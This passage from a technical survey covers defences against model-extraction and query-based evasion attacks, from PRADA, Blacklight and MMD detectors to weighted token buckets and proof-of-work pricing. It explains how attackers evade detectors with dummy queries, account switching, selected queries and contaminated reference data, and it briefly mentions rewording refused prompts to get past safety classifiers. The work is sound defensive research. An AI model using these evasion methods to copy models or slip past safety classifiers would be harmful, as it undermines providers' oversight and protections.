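The dummy queries add between 3 and 10 times the original number of queries. Juuti and colleagues call this an estimated lower bound because they calculated the distances the attacker's dummy images would need but did not make the images. Several simple ways of making them, such as adding random noise to genuine images, failed. Under a rate limit of 100 queries a day, adding 14,274 dummy queries to a 1,600-query attack lengthens it from 16 days to 159.

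PRADA's more basic gap is that it doesn't check whether inputs look like ordinary traffic. In its tests, streams of pure random noise passed as honest. An attacker who sends unrelated photographs also leaves no series for PRADA to detect, which may explain why it did so badly against Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' photograph attacks.

### Counting close neighbours

Chen and colleagues wanted to detect evasion attacks, which create near-copies in much larger numbers. They saw two weaknesses in PRADA. It compares images pixel by pixel, but a slight rotation changes almost every pixel while leaving the picture recognisable. It also considers only the overall shape of the distribution, so attackers can use dummy queries to restore that shape.

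Their detector first passes each image through a similarity encoder, a network that turns it into a list of 256 numbers. During training, the encoder saw pairs of images that were versions of the same picture, for example one rotated or brightened, and pairs that showed different things. It learned to minimise

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²),

where e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of a matching pair, e₃ and e₄ those of a non-matching pair, and m is a fixed margin. The first term pulls matching images together. The second pushes different ones apart until they are at least m from each other.

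For every new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest encodings in the same user's history and averages their distances. If the average is below a threshold, the provider closes the account and clears the history. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the images if someone sent the classifier's whole training set in random order. That rate is high if every alarm closes an account, and they acknowledge that a provider may need a lower one.

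The detector was tested against two attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. Each attack tried to find a slightly changed version of a given photograph that the classifier would give a chosen wrong label. The slope-estimation attack took 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms. The other attack, which starts from an image of the wanted class and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, took 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. Both attacks set off about one alarm for every 51 queries, which is as fast as the detector can react, because it has to find 50 neighbours before it can raise an alarm.

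Both attacks still succeeded every time, because in these tests an alarm only forced the attacker to open another account. The strength of the defence therefore depends on how much a new account costs.

Chen and colleagues also considered a patient attacker who has one account and knows exactly when the next query would set off the alarm. If the provider stores each query for 100 hours, the attacker can send about 50 near-copies before having to wait for the history to expire, so the detector in effect imposes a rate limit. The boundary attack, which set off 288 alarms, would take 28,800 hours, or more than three years. Even the best disguised attack they found set off 97 alarms and would take 13 months.

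This limit hardly affects a customer whose images are unrelated to each other. At the 1,800 queries a minute that Google's image service allowed at the time, that customer could send 10.8 million images in the same 100 hours. The encodings would take up 5.5 gigabytes, and Chen and colleagues estimated that storing them would cost 14 cents a month.

If the provider instead keeps a fixed number of recent queries, the attacker can send unrelated images until the incriminating queries drop out of the history. With a history of 10,000 queries, the best disguised attack would need about 970,000 queries and cost about $1,500 at Google's prices, compared with $20 without the defence.

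The method doesn't help against someone who prepares a misleading image on a substitute model and sends only the finished image. It also doesn't help against someone who will accept any error. A classifier with 92% accuracy gets about one in 13 ordinary images wrong, so that person only has to try a few.

Chen and colleagues suggested training the encoder on images designed to fool it. In *SEAT*, Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) used this method, called adversarial training, to build an encoder for defending against model extraction. The design suits attacks that grow a training set from seed images, because each new image closely resembles the one it was made from. According to Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, SEAT can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

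### Comparing queries from all users

If a detector keeps a separate history for each user, an attacker can reset the count by switching accounts. Li, Shan and colleagues give an example in the published version of *Blacklight* (2022), where an attack needed 322 answers. Chen and colleagues' detector rejected only six queries during the attack, and the attacker switched accounts after each rejection.

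One remedy is to put all users' queries into one history, but comparing each new image with all the others then becomes very slow. With a million stored CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues found that Chen and colleagues' method took about 240 times as long as the classifier itself, and PRADA 68 times as long. PRADA also became much less accurate, because one attacker's queries barely affect the distribution of distances when the history includes many other users' queries.

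Blacklight replaces the distance calculation with fingerprints, a technique that others had already used to find plagiarism in text:

1. It adds a secret random pattern to the image and rounds every pixel value down to one of a few levels. This removes most tiny changes, and the secret pattern keeps the attacker from knowing where the levels begin. The classifier still receives the original image.
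2. It writes all the values in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one position at a time. An image with 3,072 values gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. It converts each window into a number with a cryptographic hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but is practically impossible to reverse.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hash values as the image's fingerprint.
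5. If more than 25 of them also occur in the fingerprint of a single earlier query from any user, Blacklight rejects the new query.

A rough calculation shows why near-copies match. Suppose an attacker changes every value by 1 on a 0–255 scale and the rounding levels are 50 apart. About one value in 50 then moves to a different level. If these changes are independent, a window of 20 values stays intact with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The two fingerprints would share about 33 of their 50 entries, enough for a rejection. Two unrelated photographs share almost none. The provider can look up each entry in an index instead of comparing the query with every past image, so the search stays fast as the history grows.

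Li and colleagues ran eight evasion attacks on four image classifiers. Without a defence, the attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier succeeded in 89% to 100% of cases. When the Blacklight defence rejected the queries it recognised, none of the attacks on any of the classifiers succeeded within 100,000 queries. Seven of the attacks set off the first alarm after two to eight queries on average, and Blacklight recognised at least 96.8% of their queries. The boundary attack was harder to detect because it starts from a different image. It set off the first alarm after 18 to 42 queries, and Blacklight recognised only about 64% of its queries on the three sets of smaller images, but the unrecognised queries weren't enough to complete the attack.

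The false-alarm rate was below 0.1% on the standard test images for all four classifiers. Li and colleagues also tested photographs from the picture-sharing site Flickr, using 80,000 results for each of 20 search words. After they excluded exact duplicates, the rate ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". The rate might be higher on a live service, where a customer can send the same photograph twice. The two copies would produce identical fingerprints, so the provider would have to treat exact repeats separately or reject the second request.

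Blacklight needs to be this sensitive to small differences. Li and colleagues tested a common type of image hash that tolerates larger changes and got false alarms on over 10% of the Flickr pictures and 67% of the frames in a video collection. They also chose to reject individual queries instead of closing accounts, so an honest user who triggers a false alarm loses one answer but keeps access to the service.

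### Detection against false alarms

All of these detectors rely on a gap between how similar an attacker's queries are and how similar honest queries are. Hooda and colleagues worked out how the size of this gap limits detection. In their simplest model, the detector rounds each feature to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the result matches an earlier one. Each honest image is scattered around its own whole-number point, and a false alarm occurs when it strays into another image's cell. The attacker takes an honest image and adds random noise with standard deviation β to every feature. For a single feature, the detection rate is at most

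1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − false-alarm rate),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. The factor 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) is the chance that the noise pushes a query out of a cell when it started in the middle. The formula gives these upper limits on detection:

| Noise β | False alarms 0.1% | False alarms 1% | False alarms 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
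| 0.5 | 68.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 38.9% | 44.5% |

Accepting a hundred times as many false alarms raises the limit by six points at most. Spacing the queries more widely lowers it far more. The provider could respond by using larger cells, but then images from honest users would start to share cells.

For d features, Hooda and colleagues raise the factor 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β) to the power d. This gives the probability that the noise pushes every feature out of its cell, but a single feature leaving its cell is enough to prevent a match. Their limit on the detection rate is therefore valid but so loose for images that it allows almost any rate. The exact probability of escaping a match is 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)ᵈ. With 100 features and β = 0.25, using this formula lowers the limit from 95.5% to about 2% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A detector that requires an exact match is therefore almost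 useless on images, which is why Blacklight accepts a match of just over half the fingerprint.

Hooda and colleagues' second formula covers detectors that flag any query within some distance of an earlier one. The limit it gives falls as the attacker's noise grows or as honest queries become more alike. The formula is little help in choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate, because that rate enters only through the factor 1 / (1 − false-alarm rate), which changes by less than 1% between rates of 0.1% and 1%.

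Hooda and colleagues tested two fingerprint methods, Blacklight and PIHA, measuring false alarms on up to a million images and detection on noisy versions of 100 images. Every increase in detection came with more false alarms, and wider noise made this tradeoff worse. On large photographs, both methods performed poorly once the noise exceeded about 1% of the pixel range.

Wider spacing also makes the attacker's slope estimates less accurate. In the loan example, changing the debt by $1,000 changes confidence by 5 points. If the applicant instead compared a debt of $20,000 with no debt, confidence would rise from 45.0% to 97.8%, an average of only 2.6 points per $1,000. In a neural network, whose boundary is curved, even the direction may be wrong. Hooda and colleagues confirmed that steps based on widely spaced queries did less to push the network towards an error. But Chen and colleagues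 found that their slope-estimation attack could spread its queries considerably before it began to fail, so defenders can't rely on this effect alone.

### Prompts instead of pictures

Similarity between queries may distinguish attackers from honest users much less clearly for language models. A company's support chatbot can send the same long instructions with every customer's question, so one request may share most of its words with the next. A fingerprint of the full text would make the company look like someone sending systematic variations. The provider could compare only the part that changes, but it would first have to identify that part.

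Someone distilling a model also has less reason to send near-identical prompts, since forty versions of one programming task would add little to the training data. Similarity between prompts is a more promising signal when someone keeps rewording a refused request to get past a safety classifier, since the substance of the request has to stay the same.

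## Synthetic and off-distribution queries

Someone copying a model with thousands of unrelated prompts leaves no near-duplicate queries for a stateful detector to find. The provider can still compare those prompts with what its customers usually send. "Synthetic" describes where a query came from and "off-distribution" describes how unlikely it is in ordinary traffic, though discussions of such comparisons often treat the two as the same.

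### Origin and likelihood

Four cases show how the two properties come apart:

| Query | Synthetic? | Off-distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise sent to a road-sign classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Images from a generator trained to probe that classifier | Yes | Usually |
| Holiday photographs sent to that classifier | No | Yes |
| Fluent programming questions that a language model wrote | Yes | Often not |

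Random noise is easy to detect. Someone trying to copy a model can also train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, to produce the images that reveal most about the model. This training doesn't reward realism, so the images usually look unlike anything a customer would send. Holiday photographs would pass a test for artificial images because people took them, but they would still be unusual queries for a road-sign classifier.

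Neither kind of test catches the fluent questions. Any of them could have come from a customer, so none is an unlikely input. They are synthetic, but the provider sees only the text, not its source. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag some honest customers, who also send text that a program assembled or a model drafted. In one test on real chat logs, questions written by people set off a detector as readily as generated ones.

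### Why copiers send unusual inputs

Training data is often the most expensive part of building a model, and a copier who already had it would have little reason to copy the model. Copiers therefore query the model with inputs they can download or generate.

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) showed that nonsensical queries can be used to copy models built on BERT, a language model that anyone can download and adapt to a task. Some of their queries were random sequences of words. For a model that answers questions about a passage, they used a jumble of words as the passage and drew words from it to form questions such as "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" Other queries used real text from Wikipedia, but the questions about it were still nonsense.

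| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original's score | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, where they measure overlap with the correct answer.

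Random-word queries can work for copying a model because the copier starts from a model already pretrained on English text, so the queries only have to convey the task. When Krishna and colleagues used these queries to train a network without that pretraining, it scored at most 55.9 on question answering, compared with 79.5 when they trained it on the original model's answers to real questions.

Copiers of image models can work without any data of their own. In data-free extraction, the copier alternates between training a generator and training the copy. The generator learns to make images for which the copy and the original give different answers, and the copy then learns the original's answers. Since the provider doesn't reveal the model's gradients, the copier has to estimate them from further answers, which takes many queries. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) used a budget of 2 million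 queries to copy a classifier of house numbers, and the copy reached 95.2% accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the budget was 20 million. At one query per second, 20 million queries take 231 days, so even a plain volume limit would be a serious obstacle.

Later methods make better use of their queries. *CaBaGe* (2024), which combines several generators and sends only selected images, reports more accurate copies than earlier methods on seven data sets when the number of queries is limited. Its best copy of a 100-class classifier scored 75.96%, compared with 77.52% for the original.

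Copying a model usually takes fewer queries with public photographs than with generated images. But *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) notes that the photographs must resemble the original model's training data, both statistically and in meaning, or the copy will be poor. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues tried to copy four classifiers of birds, road signs and other objects by sending them retina scans. The copies were between 3.9% and 41.9% accurate.

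### Judging one query at a time

Atli and colleagues also built a filter that judges each image separately, to stop Knockoff Nets, an attack that sends large numbers of everyday photographs whatever the model is for. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of such photographs, and replaced its last layer with a logistic regression trained to separate the owner's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs.

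The table shows how well the attack worked without the filter, and how the filter performed on 10,000 new ImageNet photographs and on the owner's test images, which stood in for ordinary traffic.

| What the model classifies | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Attack images flagged | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 71.1% | 53.5% | 99% | 1% |
| Road signs | 98.1% | 94.8% | 99% | 1% |
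| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 94.6% | 88.2% | 96% | 4% |
| Bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 93% | 7% |
| 256 kinds of everyday object | 74.6% | 72.2% | 63% | 44% |

The rates hardly changed when the attack images came from OpenImages, another public collection, so the filter had learned more than the quirks of ImageNet. However, both collections consist of general photographs, so the test does not show how the filter would treat generated images.

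This kind of filter keeps no history, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. But as with HODA, false alarms add up for heavy users, so a limiter would have to act on the share of flagged queries rather than on a single flag.

Krishna and colleagues built a similar filter for text that used the model's confidence and internal representation of each query. They trained it to distinguish real task inputs from their Wikipedia-based queries. On two tasks it was about 99% accurate, and it did equally well on random words, which it had not seen in training. When they shuffled the words of real inputs, accuracy on the sentence-pair task fell to 87.4%. They warn that a provider wouldn't want to flag valid questions on an unfamiliar subject.

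Both filters fail if the attacker has suitable natural data. Someone who wants to copy a bird classifier can collect photographs of birds. If these follow the same distribution as customers' photographs, any rule based only on the image will flag both at the same rate, so catching 90% of the attacker's images would mean flagging 90% of customers' images too. Atli and colleagues regard this as a limit on all methods that detect off-distribution queries. Their results support this, since the filter did worst on everyday objects, where 42% of the model's classes also appear in ImageNet. Relevant images also tend to make a better copy.

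This kind of detection therefore protects some models better than others, because road-sign photographs are easy to find but few outsiders have 100,000 retina scans. Atli and colleagues conclude that no detector can stop a well-supplied attacker, and that rate limits only slow the attack while inconveniencing honest users. A pattern-based limiter is meant to slow attacks, but it has no advantage over a plain volume limit if it can't distinguish an attacker's queries from those of honest users.

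### Judging a batch of images

An honest customer may occasionally send a strange image, but someone trying to copy a model without the right data sends them continually. VarDetect, the monitor presented in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), therefore ignores single outliers and looks at each user's last 100 images together. It uses a network that condenses each image into 32 numbers. The network was trained to place the owner's training images in one region and noisy versions of them in another, so it needed no examples of attacks. VarDetect flags a user when their images as a group are too far from the training images.

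Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on three classifiers, for clothing, road signs and house numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, it caught attackers who sent random noise, altered genuine images or unrelated photographs. It did not flag honest users, even those who sent images from classes the model had never seen, such as new kinds of road sign. At 0.25, however, it flagged the users with unfamiliar classes on two of the three classifiers, and at 1.0 it missed the unrelated photographs on two.

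Blocking at the alarm cut the accuracy of the road-sign copy built from unrelated photographs from 94% to 7%. For the copy built from altered genuine images, accuracy fell only from 90% to 54%, presumably because that attacker already had some of the right data. Pal and colleagues also simulated attackers who hid their queries among genuine images. On the clothing model, a threshold of 0.25 caught these attackers when 15% of their queries were attack queries, but not when 5% were.

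*Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that compares each account's recent images with the training data one class at a time. It groups the images by the label the model gives them, measures how far each group's mean and spread are from those of the training images in that class, and weights the result by the size of the group. A customer who sends only pictures of trucks would not look unusual under this comparison, even though their images would look unusual compared with a ten-class training set as a whole.

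One experiment directly compared an account-based detector with detectors that judge single images. The model was a CIFAR-10 classifier, the honest users sent similar photographs from another collection, and the attackers sent photographs of other kinds of object. With all thresholds set to flag 5% of honest queries, two standard single-image detectors missed about 58% of attack queries. The account-based detector missed 1%, although it examined only 16 images at a time.

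Mei and colleagues state their main assumption, that honest users' queries resemble the training data more than attackers' queries do. An attacker with enough photographs of the right kind breaks this assumption, as with Atli and colleagues' filter.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

VarDetect measures the distance between two sets of images using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistic. The text detector by Liu and colleagues uses MMD to compare a window of queries with a reference batch of ordinary past queries.

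The detector compares the vectors that represent the queries' meanings. The similarity of two vectors x and y is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 if the vectors coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. Liu and colleagues average the results for four widths, which they derive from the typical distance between ordinary queries.

For a window of m queries x₁, …, xₘ and a reference batch of n queries y₁, …, yₙ, the score is

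MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums leave out the comparison of a query with itself. In words, it is the average similarity within the window, plus the average similarity within the reference batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.5 between two ordinary queries, 0.7 between two attack queries, and 0.4 between an ordinary query and an attack query. A window of ordinary queries then scores about 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and a window of attack queries scores 0.7 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4.

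If a share ρ of the queries in the window are attacks, the expected score is 0.4 × ρ². That is 0.004 when a tenth of the queries are attacks and 0.001 when a twentieth are, so halving the share cuts the expected score to a quarter. Chance variation in an ordinary window's score is roughly inversely proportional to the window's length, so the provider needs a window about four times as long to detect half the share equally well.

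Setting the threshold requires only ordinary traffic:

1. The provider draws 1,000 pairs of random batches from past ordinary queries and computes the score of each pair.
2. It sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores.
3. It compares each incoming window with 20 reference batches, averages the 20 scores and flags the window if the average exceeds the threshold.

Liu and colleagues measured 0.3% false alarms with a threshold at the 95th percentile, which might be expected to give 5%. The rate was lower because the averaging in the last step removes much of the chance variation in a single comparison. With one reference batch instead of 20, the rate was 5.3%.

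### Results on text

Liu and colleagues built fourteen pairs of attack and ordinary traffic. Eight pair Krishna and colleagues' random-word and Wikipedia queries with the real inputs for four tasks. Four use a different attack, which selects Wikipedia text for its usefulness. Of the last two, one puts reading-comprehension questions into a template and the other generates medical questions. Each window held 1,500 queries.

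The table compares MMD with adapted versions of PRADA and SEAT, and with the Mahalanobis method. The adapted PRADA measures how far each query's vector is from its nearest neighbour, and the adapted SEAT counts similar pairs of queries. The Mahalanobis method averages the queries' distances from the centre of ordinary traffic. The last five columns show how many windows each detector flagged at different shares of attack queries.

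| Detector | False alarms | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

Only the Mahalanobis method found more of the most diluted attacks than MMD, but it also flagged about one in seven ordinary windows. PRADA and SEAT did even worse in close to their original form. PRADA flagged 51.6% of ordinary streams and 49.0% of attack streams, which is no better than chance, and SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%. Both were designed to flag queries that are unusually regular or unusually alike. Text attacks can deviate in the other direction, since random Wikipedia sentences may be more varied than customers' questions. Both detectors improved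 greatly when allowed to flag deviations in either direction.

The averages for MMD hide large differences between attacks. These are the shares of windows it flagged when 5% of the queries came from Krishna and colleagues' attacks:

| Task | Random words | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 88.0% | 52.7% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 65.3% | 11.3% |
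| Answering questions about a passage | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| Answering yes-or-no questions about a passage | 90.7% | 4.0% |

The more natural Wikipedia queries are harder to detect, and they also produced better copies in all three tasks where Krishna and colleagues could compare the two kinds of query.

The choice of ordinary traffic also matters. Thirteen of the fourteen pairs used single-task research collections as ordinary traffic, and only the medical pair used real chatbot conversations. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested MMD on batches of 50 queries in a later benchmark, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* They found that it caught every batch of template-generated queries but no batch from a pool that was 80% real chat prompts.

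MMD also needs long windows to find diluted attacks. Liu and colleagues varied the window from 100 to 1,500 queries on five of the fourteen pairs. When a tenth of the queries were attacks, lengthening the window raised detection from 4.8% to 93.6%. The accounts in the campaign that Anthropic reported sent about 670 queries each, so most of them would not have filled a 1,500-query window on their own.

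### Evasion and contaminated reference data

To see what an informed attacker could do, Liu and colleagues selected attack queries that looked more like ordinary traffic. They tried two selection methods against a model that classifies film reviews:

| Queries | Flagged at 5% | Flagged at 10% or more | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 84% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Selected with a penalty for a high MMD | 70% | 100% | 67.4% |
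| Selected for closeness to ordinary queries | 78% | 100% | 67.1% |

Both methods lowered detection only in the most diluted windows, and both reduced the attacker's accuracy by about nine points. The test covered one attack on one model, and the attacker could only choose among existing Wikipedia-based queries. The comparison between random words and Wikipedia text suggests that an attacker who can write or buy realistic queries may lose less accuracy.

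The detector also depends on clean reference data. If a copying campaign has been running unnoticed for months, its queries will be among the supposedly ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues simulated this by adding attack queries to the reference pool and setting the threshold again:

| Attack queries in the reference pool | Ordinary windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% attack queries flagged |
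|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The formula explains the strange pattern in the last two rows. When the reference contains attack queries, the expected score depends on the squared difference between the share of attack queries in the window and the share in the reference. If that share is 10% in the reference, a window with 10% attack queries looks normal. A window with no attack queries differs from the reference by ten points, so the detector flags it about as often as it would flag a 10% attack against a clean reference.

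Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted set of ordinary queries and controlling what enters it later. The provider has to update the set because ordinary traffic changes, but each update could add queries from a slow attack to what the detector treats as normal.

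## Building the limiter: from stored queries to a permitted rate

A detector produces a number, such as the distance between an account's recent queries and ordinary traffic. To turn that number into a rate limit, a provider has to decide whose history a query belongs to, how much of that history to keep, and how much to slow a user down for a given number.

### Whose query it is

Each request arrives with a key, a secret string that identifies the customer's software. An account can usually have several keys, and an organisation can have several accounts. If the limiter keeps a separate history for each key, an attacker can start a new history by creating another key, but if it keeps a single history for the whole organisation, one odd project slows down everyone in it.

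Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, describes a middle course for a different rule, which governs who may read a model's stored reasoning. The company automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation on its own platform, Amazon's cloud or Google's. Accounts whose owners hide their connection are harder to link. In the copying campaigns it reported in February 2026, Anthropic relied on internet addresses and the technical details of requests, and in one campaign it also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

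Many people can also share one key. A firm that runs a chatbot forwards all its visitors' questions under its own key, so the provider sees thousands of people as one customer. If one visitor is probing the model, their queries are a small part of the account's traffic and hard to detect. If the limiter does detect them, it slows the chatbot for every visitor. The firm could avoid this by sending an anonymous label for each visitor, but the provider would have to trust them to be accurate.

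### What the service keeps

The detectors described so far need very different records. HODA keeps a few whole numbers per user and Blacklight a short fingerprint per image, but the MMD detector needs a vector for every query in its window. If each vector has 768 numbers of two bytes each, a window of 1,500 queries takes up 2.3 megabytes, and the windows of 100,000 accounts take up 230 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Storing the full text of the queries is riskier because it may include medical or business secrets, but a provider needs that text to run a new detector on old traffic.

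The retention period determines how long a patient attacker has to wait between batches of near-copies, which was 100 hours in Chen, Carlini and Wagner's example. A longer period also keeps an honest developer who ran one strange test under suspicion for longer. A fading total avoids the sudden expiry of old queries. If the service multiplies each account's total by 0.9 every day, a query loses half its weight in about a week and 96% of it in a month. An honest user's allowance then recovers without anyone reviewing the case.

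Blacklight's fingerprint lookup is fast enough to run before the model answers. Comparing a long window of queries with 20 reference batches can run in the background instead, and the result changes how much each later query counts toward the rate limit.

### From features to a score

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples offers its loan classifier to other firms. For each account's last 200 queries, it computes three shares: a is the share near the decision boundary, b is the share that are near-copies of the account's earlier queries, and c is the share that are off-distribution. It combines them into a suspicion score s between 0 and 1, using the same kind of formula as the loan model itself:

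z = 4 × (a + b + c) − 4.5, and s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Account | Near-boundary | Near-copies | Off-distribution | Suspicion s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical firm | 8% | 5% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Broker for borderline applicants | 60% | 5% | 2% | 0.14 |
| Someone mapping the boundary | 60% | 70% | 17% | 0.80 |

The broker and the prober send the same share of near-boundary queries and differ only in the other two features, so a limiter that used closeness to the boundary alone would treat them identically.

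The weights in this example are invented. A provider with records of past attacks could fit the weights to them, but the score might then miss new kinds of attack. A provider without those records can only measure how far an account's queries differ from ordinary traffic, as HODA and the MMD detector do.

### Calibrating on past traffic

Suppose the provider scores n past accounts that it believes are honest and sets the threshold at the k-th highest score. A new honest account from the same population then exceeds the threshold with probability k / (n + 1). With 9,999 past accounts and the threshold at the tenth highest score, the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. With 500 past accounts, even a threshold at the highest score gives a rate of 0.2%, so a provider with few customers can't promise a lower one.

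The provider should calibrate the combined score rather than each feature separately. Three separate tests with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each could together flag up to 0.3% of honest accounts.

The formula holds only while new traffic resembles the old. On traffic from later weeks, Khilar's detector raised false alarms at far above its nominal rate. A provider therefore has to recalibrate, but doing so also gives a slow attacker the chance to contaminate the stored queries used for calibration.

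### A weighted token bucket

The simplest way to apply a score is to make suspicious queries cost more. Let each account's bucket refill at 100 tokens an hour, and let a query cost 1 + 9s tokens. The account can then keep up a rate of

100 / (1 + 9s) queries an hour.

The typical firm, with s = 0.02, uses 1.18 tokens per query and can send about 85 queries an hour. The prober, with s = 0.8, uses 8.2 tokens per query and can send about 12. An attack that needs 50,000 queries would take 25 days at the typical firm's rate and 171 days at the prober's. No account's limit falls below 10 queries an hour, so a false alarm never blocks anyone completely.

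The main alternative is a hard cut-off, which in the table below allows the full 100 queries an hour for scores below 0.5 and none at 0.5 or above. The table also includes a gentler query weight, 1 + 9s².

| Suspicion s | Price 1 + 9s | Price 1 + 9s² | Cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85 an hour | 100 an hour | 100 an hour |
| 0.14 | 44 | 85 | 100 |
| 0.49 | 18 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.51 | 18 | 30 | 0 |
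| 0.80 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The cut-off treats accounts scoring 0.49 and 0.51 very differently, though the gap between their scores may be chance. Counting each query as 1 + 9s queries instead sharply reduces the allowance of people who are barely suspicious. A score of 0.11 is enough to halve it, and the broker loses more than half. If each query counts as 1 + 9s² queries, the broker keeps 85 queries an hour.

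That leniency also helps attackers. Suppose an attacker mixes useful queries with ordinary-looking ones, and the score equals the share of useful queries. With the cut-off, the attacker can keep that share just under half and get almost 50 useful answers an hour. With the formula that squares the score, the best share is one third, which gives 16.7 useful answers an hour. With the formula 1 + 9s, adding ordinary-looking queries never helps, so the attacker does best by sending only useful queries and gets 10 answers an hour.

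This matters when choosing a detector because the MMD score grows with the square of the share of attack queries. A provider that used the score directly as s in the price 1 + 9s would in effect be charging the squared price. Taking the square root first would remove the attacker's advantage, but it would also magnify small random variations in honest users' scores.

With a graduated query weight, a provider can set a target for honest users instead of choosing a false-alarm rate. It might require that 99% of past honest accounts keep at least 80 queries an hour. Under the weight 1 + 9s, 99% of those accounts must then score below 0.028. If they don't, the provider has to lower the multiplier of 9 or find better features.

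Attacks that need few queries can get past all of these rules. If the bucket holds 100 tokens and a new account starts with the typical score, the account can send 84 queries at once, before the service has any data on it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 48 queries to copy one of their target classifiers. A provider could give new accounts a nearly empty bucket or a higher starting score, but either change would also restrict every honest new user.

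### Charging in computation

Dziedzic and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed making users do computation instead of making them wait. Before a user can read an answer, their computer has to solve a puzzle. In a typical puzzle, the computer looks for a number that, when hashed with the query, gives a result starting with a set number of zero bits. It has to find this number by trial and error, so k zero bits take 2ᵏ attempts on average, while the service needs only one hash to check the solution. At a million attempts a second, 20 zero bits take about one second and 27 take over two minutes.

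The puzzles get harder as the answers a user receives reveal more about the training data. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method measures each query's privacy risk using private aggregation of teacher ensembles. The provider divides its training data into separate parts, trains one model (a "teacher") on each and lets the teachers vote on the query. If 98 of 100 teachers agree, no single training record made much difference to the answer, but if they split 52 to 48, a few records could have decided it, so the answer reveals more about the data. Teachers tend to disagree about inputs that are near a decision boundary or unlike anything in the training data, so users who send either kind get harder puzzles, without the provider having to decide whether they are attackers.

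Dziedzic and colleagues reported that attackers needed up to 100 times as much computation, while regular users needed at most twice as much. The burden on regular users is mild, though a phone takes longer than a server to solve the same puzzle, and every customer's software has to include a solver.

Whether a hundredfold increase deters an attacker depends on the starting amount. Suppose a puzzle takes an attacker 100 seconds and a processor core costs five cents an hour to rent. An attack with 50,000 queries would then cost an extra $69. Even for the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported, the extra cost would be about $22,000, which is small for a company training its own large language model. The computation doesn't have to take long either, because an attacker can rent many cores at once. A token bucket avoids this weakness within one account, because an attacker can't pay to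 make the bucket refill faster.

### What a flagged user loses

Slowing is one of several responses, and they differ most in what they do to someone the detector flagged by mistake:

| Response | What an honest user loses | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the account | Time; a live product may become unusable | Wait, or open more accounts |
| Demand proof of work | Computation and some delay | Rent processors |
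| Refuse the query | One answer | Rephrase or replace the query |
| Ask for identification | Privacy and time, or access for those without documents | Obtain identities |
| Ban the account | All access until an appeal succeeds | Open a new account |
| Alter the answers | Correct answers, possibly without noticing | Detect the changes and undo them |

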